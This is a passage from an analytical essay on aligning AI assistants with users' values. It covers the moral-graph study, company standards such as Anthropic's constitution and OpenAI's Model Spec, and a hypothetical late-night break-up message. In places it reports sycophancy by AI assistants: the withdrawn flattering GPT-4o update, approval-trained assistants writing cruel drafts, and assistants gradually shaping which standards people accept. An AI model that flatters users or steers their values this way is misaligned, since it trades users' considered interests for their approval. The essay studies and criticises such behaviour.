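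1. The participant says what the chatbot should consider in its reply. An interviewer built on GPT-4 asks what she pays attention to when she makes similar choices. If she offers a slogan, it may ask about her own experiences or about someone she admires.
2. The interviewer separates what she values for its own sake from practical requirements. For someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, opening hours are practical, while an atmosphere that allows an intimate conversation reflects a value.
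3. The system writes the remaining criteria on a "values card", which she can edit.
4. GPT-4 writes short stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. Other participants judge whether the person has become wiser.
5. If a majority agrees, the researchers add an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context in which it applies. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.

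Here, one value is "wiser" than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the old one or balance it against something else that matters. For example, participants agreed that helping users articulate their own understanding was wiser than giving them a list of diverse viewpoints.

Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages, to find the leading values. In a simple version, each value starts with 0.15 points and passes 85% of its total to the value judged wiser than it. If participants judge value A wiser than three other values, and value D wiser than A alone, A gets 0.15 + 3 × 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.53. D gets 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.53, or about 0.60, and ranks first although it won only one comparison. This makes sense if wisdom is transitive,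 meaning that D is also wiser than the three values A surpassed. They acknowledge that this assumption needs more research.

The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% produced a values card. After the researchers merged duplicates, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants later saw their value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants.

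The researchers also hoped that the method would bring out expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. In 60 conversations about the abortion question, participants mentioned that they had had or considered an abortion. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value in these conversations, appearing in 22% of them. As more people's judgements came in, it rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one value in one scenario.

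The graph contained only one small cycle, a loop in which each value is judged wiser than the one before it and the first is judged wiser than the last. This is weak evidence that people's judgements were consistent, because there were few opportunities for a cycle. With 100 arrows among 85 values, the average value appeared in fewer than three comparisons.

The stories are a bigger concern, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise that a convincing story could sway participants. Researchers could test this by showing some people a story in which a character moves from value A to value B, and others an equally persuasive story about the reverse move. If majorities approved of both moves, the arrow's direction would depend on the story rather than the values.

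The interviews may also have changed what people valued. Participants said they came out with a clearer idea of what was important to them. They may have discovered a value they already held or formed one while answering, and they could have thought the graph fair in either case. The trial stopped before anyone trained a model on the graph, so it measured what people thought of the graph, not how an assistant would treat them.

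### Written policies and actual behaviour

AI companies have written standards for their own assistants. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its chatbot. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority, so any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. It includes advice on balancing honesty with compassion, which an assistant has to do when someone wants comfort now but would, after thinking it over, rather have heard an unwelcome fact.

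OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which Edelman and colleagues give as an example of values written as text without a theory of what values are. After OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help when people soon come to dislike flattery. But long-term satisfaction can differ from a person's considered interests. Nora, for example, was content after losing interest in her friends.

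These documents are evidence of what the companies intend, but a model may behave differently. Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment in conversations from December 2025, before Anthropic published the new constitution on 21 January 2026, so their results can't show whether the constitution improved Claude's behaviour. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the relevant passages and one without, and give both the same personal requests. Even a clear difference would show only that the passages had worked as intended, and people could still disagree with the standard.

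### A request for a break-up message

Suppose Hannah has been unsure about her relationship for months. At one in the morning, after an argument, she asks an assistant to write a hurtful message ending it. An assistant trained on approval might write something polished and cruel, and she might give it a thumbs-up. That would fit Sharma and colleagues' finding that potentially disempowering conversations received above-average approval.

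With a role standard, the assistant can decide much of how to help Hannah without knowing whether she authentically wants to leave her boyfriend. Whether to leave is her decision, so a good assistant wouldn't argue for either choice or declare him manipulative after hearing one side. It also wouldn't refuse to help merely because she might regret the message, since helping people write is part of its job. The message will go out in her name, so the assistant should ask what she wants to tell him and not invent grievances. It should also consider her boyfriend, and could leave out a threat or a humiliating secret while still making the break-up clear.

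The standard is less helpful on whether to suggest waiting until morning. She may want to send the message now because of anger that will fade, or because she has finally found the courage to do what she has wanted to do for months. A secretary would probably type the message, while a close friend would ask whether she was sure, and the word "assistant" doesn't determine which of them to imitate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an assistant might dissuade an angry person from acting against "their better nature". To do that, it has to judge what her better nature is, which is close to estimating her idealised preferences.

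The assistant could offer once to save the draft until morning and send it then if she still wanted it sent. This would give her a chance to reconsider without overriding her. The offer would still influence some people, including some who had good reason to leave and would lose their nerve by morning.

A moral graph could give the assistant more specific guidance for the draft. Participants might agree, for example, that stating the decision clearly while leaving out remarks meant only to wound is wiser than bluntness or gentleness alone. But Hannah may believe that bluntness is a form of respect, in which case the graph would replace her value with the majority's.

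### Who sets the standard, and for whom

Someone has to decide what a good assistant does. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that Anthropic's constitution ranks the parties whose instructions count, with Anthropic first, then the businesses that build products on Claude, then users. Hannah comes last in this ranking, and her boyfriend, who will receive the message, isn't in it. The constitution is therefore quite different from a standard that everyone affected has negotiated.

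Preferentism has this problem too, because someone has to choose whose preferences to collect and how to weigh them. A written standard at least lets outsiders see what a company has chosen and object to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect people to agree on a limited set of norms more easily than on a single ranking of all possible outcomes. They suggest that where people can't agree, different groups could use different systems, as long as this does little harm to others. They would also let developers estimate what people would have agreed to, but that estimate could be as hard to check as a prediction of someone's idealised preferences.

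Negotiation can be unequal too. Li warns that participatory methods could worsen existing inequalities, because a group needs time and organisation to work out and communicate its values. Developers could pay participants and recruit the people whom an assistant's mistakes would hurt most. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour giving such people more weight in some decisions, partly because they tend to know more about the harm.

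AI systems can also shape what people accept as a good standard. If millions of people spend years with assistants that give confident verdicts on their relationships, they may come to think a good assistant should give such verdicts. A survey would then find wide support for the standard, just as Bob, after becoming a conspiracy theorist, would support being shown more conspiracy theories. The moral graph is exposed to a version of this problem because a language model conducts the interviews and writes the stories.

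A standard that many people debate in public is harder for an assistant to influence than one user's approval at the end of a chat. Researchers could also compare the judgements of heavy users with those of people who rarely use chatbots, and look for changes over time. But if the groups disagreed, researchers would still have to decide whether the heavy users had learned from experience or had merely grown used to how chatbots behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a standard should rest on reasons that nobody affected could reasonably reject, so popularity alone would not be enough. People would still have to judge which objections are reasonable, and assistants could influence those judgements too.

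A shared standard may also fit some people badly. Li notes that even within one hospital, nurses may focus on holistic care while physicians concentrate on accurate diagnosis, and combining their judgements could hide the difference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer the general worry well by arguing that a role standard governs how an assistant helps, not what each person should want. The assistant still has to learn what Hannah herself wants. If she tells it in March that she likes blunt drafts and no questions, a good assistant can work that way.

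That reply leaves open how long her instruction should last. At one in the morning in October, she may be too upset to remember giving it, and an assistant that followed it would send the message without offering to wait. A standard could require the assistant to follow her latest instruction or to check again before doing anything she can't take back. People could reasonably agree on either rule, but the two rules give priority to what Hannah wants at different times.
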